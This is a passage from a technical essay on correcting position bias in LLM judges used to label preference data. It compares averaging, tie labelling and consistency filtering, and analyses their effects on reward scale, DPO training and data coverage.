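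Those digits do carry information for some models. Zhang and colleagues, whose models answer immediately, needed a rule for deciding when they had read enough rotations. They point out that the gap between the top two probabilities saturates at 1, so it cannot separate a narrowly settled decision from an overwhelming one, whereas the gap in log-probabilities keeps growing. The log-probability gap met their 1% error target on all four combinations of model and task, while the probability gap met it on two. This evidence applies only to direct answers. When a judge reasons first, the final token's probability is conditional on the rationale it sampled, and another rationale might have favored the other response.

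The formula requires the probability of each verdict over all the rationales that the judge might write. A pipeline can estimate it by sampling several rationales in each order and counting wins, which is the only option if the judge's provider returns only text. But five wins out of five give an estimated probability of 1 and infinite log-odds. The common fix is to add a small constant, often one half, to the counts of wins and losses, so that k wins in n samples give log-odds of log((k + ½)/(n − k + ½)).

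Suppose A wins five of five samples when it comes first and one of five when it comes second. With one half added to each count of wins and losses, the log-odds are 2.40 and −1.10, which average to 0.65 and give a label of 0.66. Adding 1 instead gives 0.61, close to the plain win rate of 0.60. With so few samples, the result depends heavily on an arbitrary constant, and every such constant pulls the label towards one half.

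For a judge with Δ = 1 and b = 2, five samples in each order with the half-vote correction recover an average gap of about 0.57. This is better than the 0.45 from averaging probabilities, but it takes ten queries per pair and still misses almost half of the gap. Fitting the order effect on many pairs at once makes better use of the same verdicts. Cai and colleagues caution that even then, a finite estimate may not exist if the verdicts are too one-sided.

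With one verdict per order and no ties, the averaged label is 1 if A wins twice, 0 if B wins twice and one half if each wins once.

### One random order or both

Labeling each pair in both orders doubles the number of model calls. A pipeline could instead pick one order at random for each pair and ask once. A soft label would then be p₁ half the time and p₂ half the time, so its expected value is p_avg. Because the cross-entropy loss is linear in the label, the expected loss is also the same as with the averaged label. Given unlimited data, the reward model would learn the same scores either way, with the same shrinkage, since the expected label is p_avg rather than σ(Δ).

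Querying the judge once per pair, in a random order, gives noisier labels than averaging both orders. For Δ = 1 and b = 2, the single-query label is either 0.95 or 0.27, with a standard deviation of 0.34, while the average of both orders is always 0.61. When the judge samples a verdict instead of returning probabilities, the average of two queries in randomly chosen orders has a variance of 0.119, compared with 0.060 for one query in each order. A pipeline that queries each pair twice should therefore use both orders.

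It is harder to decide whether to use the second query on the same pair or a new one. A reward model generalises across responses, so the noise in single labels partly averages out over a large dataset, and new pairs also cover more prompts. This favours judging each pair once, in a random order, when pairs are plentiful and labels are soft. Hard labels can favour querying both orders. For example, a judge with Δ = 1 and b = 2 that always names its likelier answer picks B whenever B comes first, so one query in a random order gives the wrong winner half the time, while rounding the probability averaged over both orders always gives the right one.

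Wang and colleagues ran an early version of this comparison. When they did not balance positions, they chose the order at random and averaged the results over 100 runs. GPT-4 matched the human majority on 60.9% of the 80 questions with six samples in one order, and on 62.5% with three samples in each order. For ChatGPT the figures were 55.6% and 58.8%. The gains amount to about one question for GPT-4 and three for ChatGPT. Balancing also raised the API cost by roughly a quarter, because each order needs its own prompt.

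*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of a different kind of order, the order of the scores a judge can choose from, using six open-weight judges and two datasets. Each judge read one response and chose a score from a list of five described options. The judges favoured options at certain positions in the list. They scored each item ten times with one of three designs, and the paper compared the average scores with human ratings. The fixed design repeated one order, the random design shuffled the list each time, and the balanced design put every score in every position equally often.

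Balanced and random orders did not differ significantly in 10 of the 12 comparisons. The balanced design beat the fixed one in 8 of the 12 and never did worse, with the clearest gains for strongly biased judges. Repeating the fixed order ten times gave only 8% of the improvement that ten balanced orders gave over a single reading, so the benefit came mainly from varying the order. For the judges that benefited, about two thirds of the improvement came by the third ordering and 85% by the fifth.

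Xu and colleagues conclude that random shuffling is enough when the aim is agreement with human ratings. Their result supports shuffling when the pipeline asks several times per item, because ten random orders are already roughly balanced. It gives weaker support for asking only once, which is where random order saves the most money in preference labelling. A correlation over a whole dataset can also hide changes in individual choices. When they ranked four candidate responses per prompt, the fixed order and the balanced orders produced different top candidates on 15% to 41% of prompts. They did not train a reward model on either set of scores.

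### Gains and losses in essay scoring

*LCES* (Shibata and Miyamura, 2025), a study of automated essay grading, is closer to the preference-label setting because it trains a scoring model on a judge's pairwise verdicts. Shibata and Miyamura asked five language models which of two student essays was better, then trained a small network to give each essay one score that fits the verdicts, using the cross-entropy loss from reward modelling. They compared the resulting grades with human grades using quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. It penalises large errors more than small ones.

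Their correction shows the judge the essays in both orders but does not average probabilities. The judge reasons first, then returns "Essay 1", "Essay 2" or "tie". If the two verdicts agree, the label stands, and otherwise it becomes 0.5. This tie labelling differs from averaging the verdicts only when the judge calls a tie in one order and names a winner in the other, where averaging would give 0.75 or 0.25.

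The table gives the share of verdicts that changed after a swap and the agreement with human graders, without and with the correction, on two essay datasets (ASAP and TOEFL11).

| Judge | Changed, ASAP | Agreement, ASAP | Changed, TOEFL11 | Agreement, TOEFL11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 42.8% | 0.611 → 0.617 | 51.4% | 0.510 → 0.536 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28.8% | 0.630 → 0.635 | 39.0% | 0.588 → 0.608 |
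| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.6% | 0.661 → 0.670 | 23.8% | 0.628 → 0.633 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.8% | 0.633 → 0.630 | 10.5% | 0.664 → 0.658 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 0.649 → 0.653 | 17.0% | 0.648 → 0.645 |

Agreement rose in seven of the ten cases. The three in which it fell all used GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini. Shibata and Miyamura conclude that the correction generally helps more when the judge is less consistent. The TOEFL11 results fit this conclusion well, but the ASAP results fit it only loosely, because Mistral-7B changed its verdict on 42.8% of pairs and gained less than Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the changes are below 0.01, and the three losses may be due to chance.

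The baseline probably explains part of why the gains were small. Shibata and Miyamura drew their 5,000 pairs at random from all *ordered* pairs, so the uncorrected verdicts presumably already came from a random order and had no systematic shift to remove. The scoring network could also average out noise across many comparisons. On TOEFL11, with 1,100 test essays, each essay appeared in at least nine comparisons on average. Preference datasets may have far fewer verdicts per response, so correcting the order could help more there than it did for the essays.

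## Tying or discarding pairs whose verdict flips

Averaging labels every pair, including those where the judge's verdict changed with the order. A stricter rule accepts a verdict only if the same response wins in both orders. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues proposed this rule for comparing chatbots in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), with every other pair counted as a tie. They describe it as conservative, and suggest a more aggressive alternative of assigning positions at random, which they expect to work at large scale.

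A leaderboard can count a tie as a third kind of result, but a training set needs labels that a loss function can use. Tie labelling gives a flipped pair a target probability of one half, while consistency filtering deletes the pair. If the judge samples its verdicts, a reward model trained with tie labels underestimates the reward gaps between answers, and one trained on the filtered pairs learns gaps exactly twice as large as they should be.

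Either rule affects many pairs when the responses are similar. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn MT-bench question twice, then asked three judges which answer was better. When the order of the answers was swapped, GPT-4 gave consistent results on 65.0% of questions, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. *JudgeLM* (2023), which trains a judge on swapped copies of its examples, objected that the tie rule doubles the cost without making the judge more reliable. The rule does leave the judge as biased as before, but it changes the labels, and how they change depends on whether the pipeline ties or discards the inconsistent pairs.

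### What current pipelines do

The essay-scoring study by Shibata and Miyamura is a clear case of tie labelling.

*ZooWork-ShopRanker* (Xue, Liu and Hu, 2026) trains rerankers, models that reorder the products a shop's search engine has found, with the same pairwise logistic loss that reward models use. It applies the filter when building its benchmark. Three judges from different model families each saw 23,000 pairs of products in both orders. A judge that picks different products in the two orders counts as abstaining, as if it had declared a tie. A pair stays if at least one judge picks the same product in both orders and no other judge picks the rival product both times.

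Of the pairs, 10,511 (45.7%) survived. Nearly all the others were dropped because all three judges abstained. At least two judges gave a verdict on 6,427 pairs, and they chose different products on 139 of these, about 2%. Judges from different families therefore seldom contradict each other when their verdicts stay the same after the order is swapped.

The number of surviving pairs depends heavily on the judge. Gemma-4-31B chose the same product in both orders on 43.0% of the 23,000 benchmark pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 30.8% and Qwen3.5-122B on 8.5%. These figures do not separate flips from declared ties among the remaining pairs. Xue and colleagues kept a training pair only if Gemma and Qwen both chose the same product in both orders. Qwen's rate means that at most 8.5% of the benchmark pairs could pass that test, but the survival rate may differ for the training pairs, which came from other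 search traffic. The core of the training set is about 4,400 pairs.

Other pipelines apply the idea to something smaller than a pair, or soften it:

- *CriterAlign* (2026) has its judge compare two pieces of code on several criteria and drops only the criteria whose verdict changes after a swap. Before filtering, response A won 44.4% of the criterion verdicts and B won 31.5%. Afterwards the figures were 40.3% and 42.0%.
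- *TUR-DPO* (2026) swaps the order as well, but keeps ties and uncertain pairs in the training set at a smaller weight.
- *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) collects 32 votes on each pair from Qwen3-32B and then removes ties, so a few contrary votes need not cost it the pair.

*FinTrace* (2026) filters pairs after a single comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compares a reference sequence of tool calls with the model's own attempt, in random order, and only the pairs where it prefers the reference go into DPO training. Every kept label favors the reference, so the order effect cannot reverse any of them, but it does influence which pairs are kept. With Δ = 0.5, b = 1 and no declared ties, the probability of keeping a pair is 0.82 if the reference came first and 0.38 if it came second.

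### A tie label is an average of two verdicts

For a judge that must name a winner, tie labelling is the same thing as averaging the two hard verdicts. If the judge draws them independently, the expected label is

p₁p₂ + ½ · [p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂] = ½ · (p₁ + p₂)

because the p₁p₂ terms cancel. This is p_avg, the label that Lee and colleagues compute from token probabilities. The equality does not actually need independence, since the expected value of a mean is the same however the two verdicts are correlated.

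With the plain cross-entropy loss, tie labels therefore shrink the gap just as averaged probabilities do, and they are noisier. For Δ = 1 and b = 2, each tie label is 0, 0.5 or 1, while the averaged probability is always 0.61.

In their survey, Li and colleagues interpret a flip as a sign that the judge cannot confidently tell the two responses apart, which is reasonable if the judge has a small order effect. If the order effect is large, it causes most of the flips, and they give very little information about the responses. For example, a judge with b = 4.7 flips on 94% of pairs with a gap of 2, even though it would pick the better response 88% of the time if order had no effect.

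Whether tying a pair differs from discarding it also depends on the loss function. The DPO variant in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization* ignores pairs labelled one half and treats labels of 0 and 1 as ordinary hard labels, so with that loss, tying flipped pairs is the same as discarding them. With a loss that uses ties, the same labels would include the flipped pairs in training.

### What the filter leaves behind

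The next result is a direct calculation from the additive order model and does not come from a published paper. Suppose again that the judge draws its two verdicts independently. A wins both with probability p₁p₂, and B wins both with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Among the pairs that the filter keeps, the odds that the label names A are therefore

p₁p₂ / [(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)] = e^(Δ + b) · e^(Δ − b) = e^(2Δ)

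The order effect has gone, and the log-odds are 2Δ where an unbiased judge would give Δ.

If the judge with Δ = 1 and b = 2 compares 1,000 pairs like this one in both orders, on average A wins both verdicts on 256 pairs, B wins both on 35, and the verdict flips on 709. Tie labelling uses all 1,000 pairs and estimates a gap of 0.45. The filter uses only the 291 consistent pairs and estimates a gap of log(256/35), or about 2.

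The kept labels fit a Bradley–Terry model in which every latent reward is doubled. The three summaries with rewards of 1.5, 1.0 and 0 get 3, 2 and 0. The log-odds still add up across the three pairs (1 for A over B, 2 for B over C, 3 for A over C), whereas the log-odds of averaged probabilities generally do not.

The bias b can vary from pair to pair, because it cancels within each pair before any pooling. The additive form is hardly an assumption either, since any two log-odds can be written as Δ + b and Δ − b, where Δ is their mean and b is half their difference. So for any judge with independent verdicts, the log-odds of the filtered label are twice the mean of the log-odds in the two orders. The filter needs only verdicts, whereas the previous repair needed trustworthy token probabilities to get that mean. This makes the filter convenient for judges that write out their reasons first.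 The remaining assumption is that the Δs of different pairs are differences between fixed rewards.

Statisticians call this method conditional likelihood. It conditions on the part of the data that carries the unwanted (nuisance) parameter, so that what is left depends only on the parameter of interest. Here that part is the number of times A won in first position minus the number of times it won in second position. When this difference is 0, the same response won twice, and the odds that it was A depend on Δ alone. When it is 1 or −1, the verdict flipped, and such pairs give only the ratio F/S, which depends on b alone. Medical researchers use the same method in matched case–control studies to remove each pair's baseline risk.

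#### The effect on DPO

DPO fits a Bradley–Terry model by maximum likelihood, as *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) explains. In the form that *FairJudge* (2026) gives, the probability that A is preferred to B is σ(βD), where

D = log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − log(π(B)/π_ref(B))

is how much further the policy has raised A than B relative to the reference model. A perfect fit makes βD equal to the log-odds in the labels. With labels from a judge that had no order effect, D would be Δ/β. With filtered labels it is 2Δ/β, which is the same as Δ/(β/2). Training on filtered pairs as if nothing had changed therefore acts like halving β.

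With β = 0.1 and Δ = 0.5, for example, D goes from 5 to 10, so the policy's odds of writing A over B become about 22,000 times the reference model's odds, instead of 148 times. Real training stops well short of a perfect fit, but it moves toward the more extreme target. A developer can correct this by doubling β or, equivalently, by putting a factor of 2 in front of the reward difference inside σ. In RLHF, the developer can halve the reward model's scores instead.

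This also complicates experiments. If a team trains once on all pairs and once on filtered pairs with the same β, the filtered run has both cleaner labels and a weaker pull towards the reference model. A lower β might have produced any gain without filtering, and a loss might come from over-training.

A panel of judges increases the scale further. In the ShopRanker training set, two judges must both name the same response in both orders. If their gaps are Δ₁ and Δ₂ and all four verdicts are independent draws, the log-odds of a kept label are 2Δ₁ + 2Δ₂, with each judge's order effect cancelling separately. When the two judges have the same gap, the log-odds are four times that gap.

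### How many pairs survive

Adding the probabilities of the two kept outcomes gives the share of pairs that the filter keeps:

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) = cosh Δ / (cosh Δ + cosh b)

where cosh x = (eˣ + e⁻ˣ)/2, which is 1 at zero and grows quickly in both directions. The sign of b does not matter. When the gap equals the order effect, the filter keeps exactly half the pairs.

| Gap Δ | Kept, b = 0 | Kept, b = 1 | Kept, b = 2 | Kept, b = 4.7 | Kept labels that name A (any b) |
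|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

The columns show that a filtered dataset over-represents wide gaps, and the rows show that a more biased judge yields fewer usable labels. At a gap of 1, a judge with b = 4.7 yields about 3 usable labels for every 100 pairs, or 200 calls. These labels are as good as those from an unbiased judge under the same filter, but each takes about 22 times as many calls.

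Even with an unbiased judge, the filter discards 39% of pairs at a gap of 1. Those verdicts flip by chance alone, so the filter removes good labels and the only gain is the doubled scale.

*Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports how often four judges reversed their verdicts: Gemma on 78.8% of pairs, Yi on 53.4%, Llama on 47.3% and Qwen on 42.1%, with 55.4% overall. Filtering out the reversed pairs would discard more than half of the dataset. The paper also calculates that, if content played no part, Gemma would have to choose one position 88% of the time and Yi 63% to reverse this often. These figures correspond to order effects of about 2.0 and 0.5. Since content presumably matters on many pairs, the real order effects are probably larger.

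### Judges that hardly vary

The analysis of doubled rewards applies only when verdicts are sampled at random. At temperature 0, a judge's verdict flips only when the gap between its ratings of the two responses is smaller than its order effect, so the filter keeps exactly the pairs with wider gaps. Every kept pair is labeled in favor of the response the judge rates higher.

Noise-free labels don't determine how far apart the rewards should be, because the loss on a hard label keeps falling as the gap grows. Statisticians call this separation, and Cai and colleagues warn that a finite estimate may not exist because of it. In practice, the size of the learned rewards depends on the training setup, such as a penalty on large scores or when training stops, though the order of the rewards can still be right.

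The two cases are ends of one scale. For a judge that answers immediately, sampling at temperature T divides its log-odds by T, so the kept labels have log-odds of 2Δ/T. At T = 1 this is the doubling above, at T = 0.5 the rewards quadruple, and as T approaches zero they grow without limit. The judge's temperature thus sets the scale of the reward, which few people would expect when they choose it. (A judge that reasons first also samples its reasoning, and the simple division no longer applies.)

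Labelling flipped pairs as ties can set a scale for the rewards where discarding them cannot. Suppose a judge at temperature 0 has b = 0.8, and three responses have rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The verdict flips for both neighbouring pairs, which become ties, while the best response beats the worst in both orders. With the plain cross-entropy loss, the two ties pull the rewards together and the win pushes them apart, so the fitted rewards of neighbours end up about 0.76 apart. The fitted rewards are finite and correctly ordered, but their spacing depends more on the pattern of ties than on the true gaps.

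A judge's verdict can change even when the answer order doesn't. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) ran two judges ten times on each of 80 prompts, with the same two answers in the same order. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same verdict all ten times on 92.5% of prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so on 82.3% with one order and 76.3% with the other. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) compared swapping the answers with repeating the request, using judges that assess edited images. One of them, qwen3.5, reversed 60.9% of its verdicts after a swap and 10.5% when the request was repeated.

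So these judges are nearly deterministic on most pairs. The formula for the kept labels still holds as long as the draws are independent, but the log-odds on a typical pair are so large that its label is nearly certain. Only the minority of pairs with less certain labels carry much information about the scale. I expect filtered labels from such judges to give a fairly reliable ranking but an unreliable reward scale, although none of these studies trained a reward model to test this.

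### Agreement between orders can repeat an error

*Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* notes that the two-order rule "filters rather than resolves" the instability. The rule does even less about errors unrelated to answer order, so a verdict that survives the swap can still be wrong.

*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on JudgeBench, a set of pairs with reference answers. On pairs that did not flip, the judges matched the reference 60–69% of the time, so 31–40% of the labels kept by filtering with these judges would be wrong. On pairs that flipped, their verdicts in the original order were right 47–51% of the time. A flip always includes one verdict for each response, so the accuracies in the two orders must add up to 100% however hard the pairs are. The 47–51% figure is therefore weak evidence that flipped pairs are hard.

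Length is one source of shared error. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and padded each with a reworded copy of the list that added nothing. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did in 8.7%. Swapping the answers does not remove this bias, because the padded answer is longer in either order.

The filter also strengthens such errors, because it doubles everything in Δ, including the judge's mistakes. Suppose B is better than A by 0.5 in log-odds, but the judge adds 1 in favour of A because A is longer. Δ is then 0.5 in favour of A. A judge with no order effect would pick A 62% of the time, but A wins 73% of the labels that the filter keeps.

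Zheng and colleagues found that adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 77.5%, but they warned that high consistency may not imply high accuracy and left the examples out. *Human or Synthetic?* repeats the caution for its 32 votes. On average, 91.9% of them matched the majority on helpfulness pairs and 88.1% on summaries, so the labels are stable, but people might still disagree with them.

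### Treating the tie as an outcome

Tie labelling forces three outcomes into a model that has two. Statisticians extended the Bradley–Terry model to cover ties long ago. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) gives the version that Davidson published in 1970. Each outcome gets a weight, and its probability is its share of the total:

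A wins: e^(s_A)   B wins: e^(s_B)   tie: ν · e^((s_A + s_B)/2)

Here s is the latent reward and ν sets how common ties are. Rao and Kupper's 1967 model instead uses a threshold α, so that A wins with probability σ(Δ − α), B wins with probability σ(−Δ − α), and the rest are ties. The model can be pictured as a judge that perceives the gap with some random error and declares a tie if the perceived gap is smaller than α. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) notes that ties become more likely in both models as the gap shrinks.

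Flips fit the Davidson model exactly if the two verdicts are independent draws, though this is also a calculation from the additive model and not a published result. Multiplying the probabilities for the two orders gives weights of e^(2r_A) for two wins by A, e^(2r_B) for two wins by B, and 2 cosh b · e^(r_A + r_B) for a flip. This is Davidson's formula with doubled rewards and ν = 2 cosh b, so ν is 2 with no order effect, 3.1 at b = 1 and 110 at b = 4.7. A judge at temperature 0 instead behaves like a Rao–Kupper judge with no random error and a threshold of |b|.

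The choice between Davidson's tie model and Rao and Kupper's matters when ties are deleted. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) points out that only Davidson's satisfies Luce's choice axiom, which requires the ratio of the two win probabilities to equal the ratio of the two strengths e^(s). Deleting ties therefore leaves a Bradley–Terry model under Davidson's but not under Rao and Kupper's. With α = 1.1 in Rao and Kupper's model, for example, deleting ties multiplies the log-odds of small reward gaps by about 1.5 but adds a roughly constant 1.1 to those of large gaps, so no rescaling restores the original rewards.

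#### When the judge can declare a tie

Many judges can also answer "tie" in a single order. In Davidson and Beaver's model, the order effect does not change the tie weight, and the filter still works. Pairs on which the same response wins in both orders have log-odds of 2Δ, as before.

*Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* describes a lenient variant of the two-order rule, which also accepts a pair if the judge picks a winner in one order and declares a tie in the other. Under the same model, the log-odds for these additional pairs are Δ, since b again cancels but only one verdict contributes. The lenient rule keeps more data without reintroducing the order effect, but its labels are on two scales. A pipeline that uses it should apply the factor of 2 only to pairs where the same response wins in both orders.

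#### Training on ties

*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) trains reward models with a tie-aware Bradley–Terry model and reports benefits, and *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* incorporates both classical tie models into DPO. The first paper lists as a limitation its lack of real preference data with ties marked by human annotators, which are expensive to collect. Judging each pair in both orders produces many ties with a second query per pair, but many of these ties reflect the judge's order effect more than the quality of the responses.

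The Davidson likelihood accounts for this. When two rewards are currently 1 apart, the slope of the loss measures how strongly a flipped pair pulls them together. Plain cross-entropy with a label of one half gives a slope of 0.23 for every judge. The Davidson likelihood gives 0.38 for a judge with b = 1, whose flips are some evidence of a small gap, and 0.02 for a judge with b = 4.7, whose flips are almost no evidence of one. The fit can estimate ν from the share of flips, so nobody has to choose the weight of a flip in advance.

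This gain depends on b being roughly the same for all of a judge's pairs. If b is large for some kinds of prompt and small for others, a single ν fits neither, and the model treats an order effect as a close comparison or the reverse. The filter doesn't need this assumption because it discards the flipped pairs.

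## What filtering does to close comparisons

Discarding flipped pairs reduces the share of close comparisons in the training data, because close pairs flip most often. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of pairs at gaps of 0.5, 2 and 4, and the judge samples its verdicts and has b = 2. By the retention formula, about 23%, 50% and 88% of the pairs at these gaps are kept, respectively. The closest pairs fall from a third of the data to 14%, while the widest rise to 55%. The table shows the same calculation for other order effects.

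| Order effect b | Pairs kept | Share with gap 0.5 | Share with gap 2 | Share with gap 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 23% | 35% | 42% |
| 1 | 69% | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 2 | 54% | 14% | 31% | 55% |
| 4.7 | 14% | 5% | 15% | 80% |

At temperature 0, a judge with b = 1 would remove every pair with a gap of 0.5 and keep all the others.

Hard comparisons also cluster in certain tasks, so the filter can change the subject matter of a dataset. *J4R* (2025), which presents a method for training judges, reports that judges pick the same response in both orders less often as tasks get harder, and that their consistency is very poor on reasoning. The affected tasks differ between judges. DeepSeek-V3.1 was much less consistent on hard instruction-following pairs than on hard mathematics pairs. At the rates that Feng and colleagues measured, a filter would turn a dataset with equal numbers of each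 into one that is about two thirds mathematics. (A filter would also drop pairs that the judge calls a tie in both orders, so the real share could be lower.)

### Coverage

Theoretical work on offline RLHF, which trains on a fixed set of comparisons, studies this problem under the name coverage. In a linear model, each response has a list of features φ, such as whether its answer is correct and how long it is, and its latent reward is a weighted sum of them, r = θ · φ. A comparison between A and B then depends only on the difference d = φ(A) − φ(B), because Δ = θ · d. If a feature never differs within a pair, it adds nothing to any Δ, so its weight doesn't affect the labels.

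Combinations of features can have the same problem. If the longer response in every pair also has proportionally more caveats, the labels determine a combined weight for length and caveats but not the separate weight of each. For any direction v in feature space, the sum of (v · d)² over all pairs measures how much the comparisons vary along v. If that sum is zero, the data do not determine the weight along v, and if it is small, the estimate is poor. The theory often requires the comparisons to vary only in the directions that separate a good policy's responses from those that training might favour by mistake.

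Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, call narrow coverage the root cause of misspecified rewards and show its effect on DPO with a small example. A model can write one of three responses. The reference model splits its probability between y₁ and y₂ and never writes y₃, and the dataset contains one comparison, in which y₁ beats y₂. Any policy that never writes y₂ minimizes the DPO loss, including one that writes y₁ 10% of the time and y₃ 90% of the time, even though y₃ appears in no comparison. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, avoids this outcome because its penalty for leaving the reference model keeps the probability of y₃ at zero.

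They then trained small networks on a toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses, using a dataset that covered only some of the pairs. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. A filter that removes comparisons can leave more responses uncovered.

### Correct labels and a missing price

Filtering can also hide how much a feature is worth, even when every label it keeps is right. For example, a judge at temperature 0 with b = 1 might score two attributes, giving 3 for a correct answer and 0.5 for a clear explanation.

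| How the two responses differ | Gap | Winner in the two orders | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one is correct, equally clear | 3 | the correct one, twice | kept |
| One is correct and clear, the other neither | 3.5 | the correct one, twice | kept |
| One is correct but unclear, the other clear but wrong | 2.5 | the correct one, twice | kept |
| Equally correct, only one is clear | 0.5 | whichever comes first | dropped |

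Each kept label names the response that the judge rates higher. But the filtered dataset would be the same if the judge gave clarity no weight, or a weight of −0.9. Correctness would still decide the first three rows, and the judge's choices in the last row would still flip when the answers are swapped. The labels are therefore not enough to tell whether the judge likes or dislikes clarity.

The weight the reward model gives clarity then depends on the mix of pairs. If correct responses are clearer as often as they are less clear, the loss is lowest when clarity has a weight of zero. If correct responses in the kept pairs tend to be less clear, perhaps because they are more technical, training can lower the loss by giving clarity a negative weight, even though nothing in the judge's preferences supports that.

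Clarity varies in the second and third rows, so the coverage measure above is not zero, but the labels in those rows do not change with clarity.

With tie labelling, the pairs in the last row stay in the dataset with a label of one half. The plain cross-entropy loss on these pairs is lowest when the reward model gives clarity no weight, so the model learns to ignore clarity, and more such pairs strengthen the effect. Filtering leaves that weight undetermined, so labels from another judge could still set it, whereas tie labels would pull it back toward zero.

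If the same judge instead samples its verdicts at temperature 1, the filter keeps 42% of the pairs that differ only in clarity. Filtering then doubles the scale of all the rewards, so clarity keeps its correct weight relative to correctness, and a reward model could learn that weight from enough data.

With a deterministic judge, the filter probably discards a larger share of pairs as training proceeds. Once the policy answers nearly every question correctly, most new pairs differ only in clarity, and the filter leaves almost none to train on.

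### How much a close label is worth

Labels on the close pairs that a filter removes give the most information about the gap between the two responses. This is measured by Fisher information, which for a single Bradley–Terry comparison with gap Δ equals σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)). It peaks at 0.25 when the gap is zero, and falls to 0.235 at a gap of 0.5 and 0.018 at a gap of 4. One label at a gap of 0.5 therefore gives about as much information as 13 labels at a gap of 4. The better response wins 95% of the time at a gap of 3, 98% at a gap of 4 and 99% at a gap of 5, so it takes many labels to tell these gaps apart.

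The same calculation works for filtered data. A kept label has log-odds of 2Δ, so its information about Δ is 4σ(2Δ)(1 − σ(2Δ)). Multiplying this by the share of pairs that survive filtering gives the information left per original pair. For the dataset at the start of this section, with b = 2, that is 0.18 at a gap of 0.5, 0.035 at a gap of 2 and 0.001 at a gap of 4. The close pairs make up 14% of the filtered labels but supply about 83% of the remaining information about gaps.

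An unbiased judge's two verdicts on a pair with a gap of 0.5 would give 0.47 of information, so the biased judge and the filter together lose more than half of it. Most of that loss comes from the judge, since even someone who knew b exactly could extract only 0.22 from the same two biased verdicts. When the judge samples its verdicts, filtering therefore removes little information from close pairs beyond what the order effect has already destroyed. Wide pairs lose far more, because filtering discards the occasional flips that would show how wide the gap is.

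All of this assumes that the judge's latent reward is the right one. Close labels are also the likeliest to be wrong, for two reasons:

- **Sampling noise.** A judge with no order effect names the lower-rated response 38% of the time at a gap of 0.5, but only 2% of the time at a gap of 4.
- **Misjudgment.** Suppose the judge's gap on each pair equals the gap that people would see plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The judge then rates the wrong response higher on 31% of pairs whose true gap is 0.5, but on only 2% of pairs whose true gap is 2.

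Sampling noise averages out over many labels, and the Bradley–Terry model already allows for it. The judge's misjudgments remain however often the pipeline repeats the question or swaps the order of the answers. If they are large, the label on a close comparison can be very informative about the judge's preferences but nearly useless for predicting what people prefer.

### Training without the close pairs

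No published experiment seems to have trained on the same preference data with and without an order-agreement filter. The studies below instead filter by score margin, reward model, validation loss or annotator. They are still relevant because, for a judge at temperature 0, the order-agreement filter is itself a margin filter, with a threshold set by the judge's bias rather than chosen by the developer.

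Some developers discard close comparisons. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes a Japanese model family whose developers sampled four responses to each prompt and had a judge model score them for helpfulness from 1 to 10. They trained on the best and worst responses only if the best scored above 6 and the two were at least 2 points apart, so a prompt whose responses scored 8, 8, 7 and 7 would contribute nothing. This pipeline has no pairwise order effect to correct, because the judge scores responses instead of choosing between two of them.

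Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) test close pairs most directly in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 pairs in which language models rated every response. About half of the pairs differ by less than one point. They split the data into three groups by the size of this difference, drew 5,000 pairs from each, and trained LLaMA-3-8B on each set with DPO. The closer the pairs, the worse the model did on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 prompts on which a language-model judge compares a model's responses with those of GPT-4-Turbo. Training on close pairs also reduced the loss more slowly and separated the rewards of preferred and rejected responses less.

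They also trained models on 2,000 pairs whose two responses had identical ratings, so the choice of winner was arbitrary. LLaMA-3-8B's win rate fell from 10.2% to 6.3% when both responses were good and to 7.6% when both were bad. Mistral-7B's win rate rose slightly from 1.2%. Arbitrary hard labels can therefore make a model worse, and forcing a biased judge to pick a winner on close pairs would produce labels that are nearly as arbitrary.

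Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, instead use validation loss to identify difficult pairs. They split the dataset in half, train a DPO model on each half, and record its loss on the pairs in the other half. They do this for three splits and average each pair's losses. The average is high when models trained on other data fail to predict the pair's label. Their method, Selective DPO, trains only on the pairs with the lowest losses, presented from easy to hard. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 9–16% higher than ordinary DPO's. Most of the gain came from leaving out the difficult pairs, since shuffling the easy ones did about as well as sorting them.

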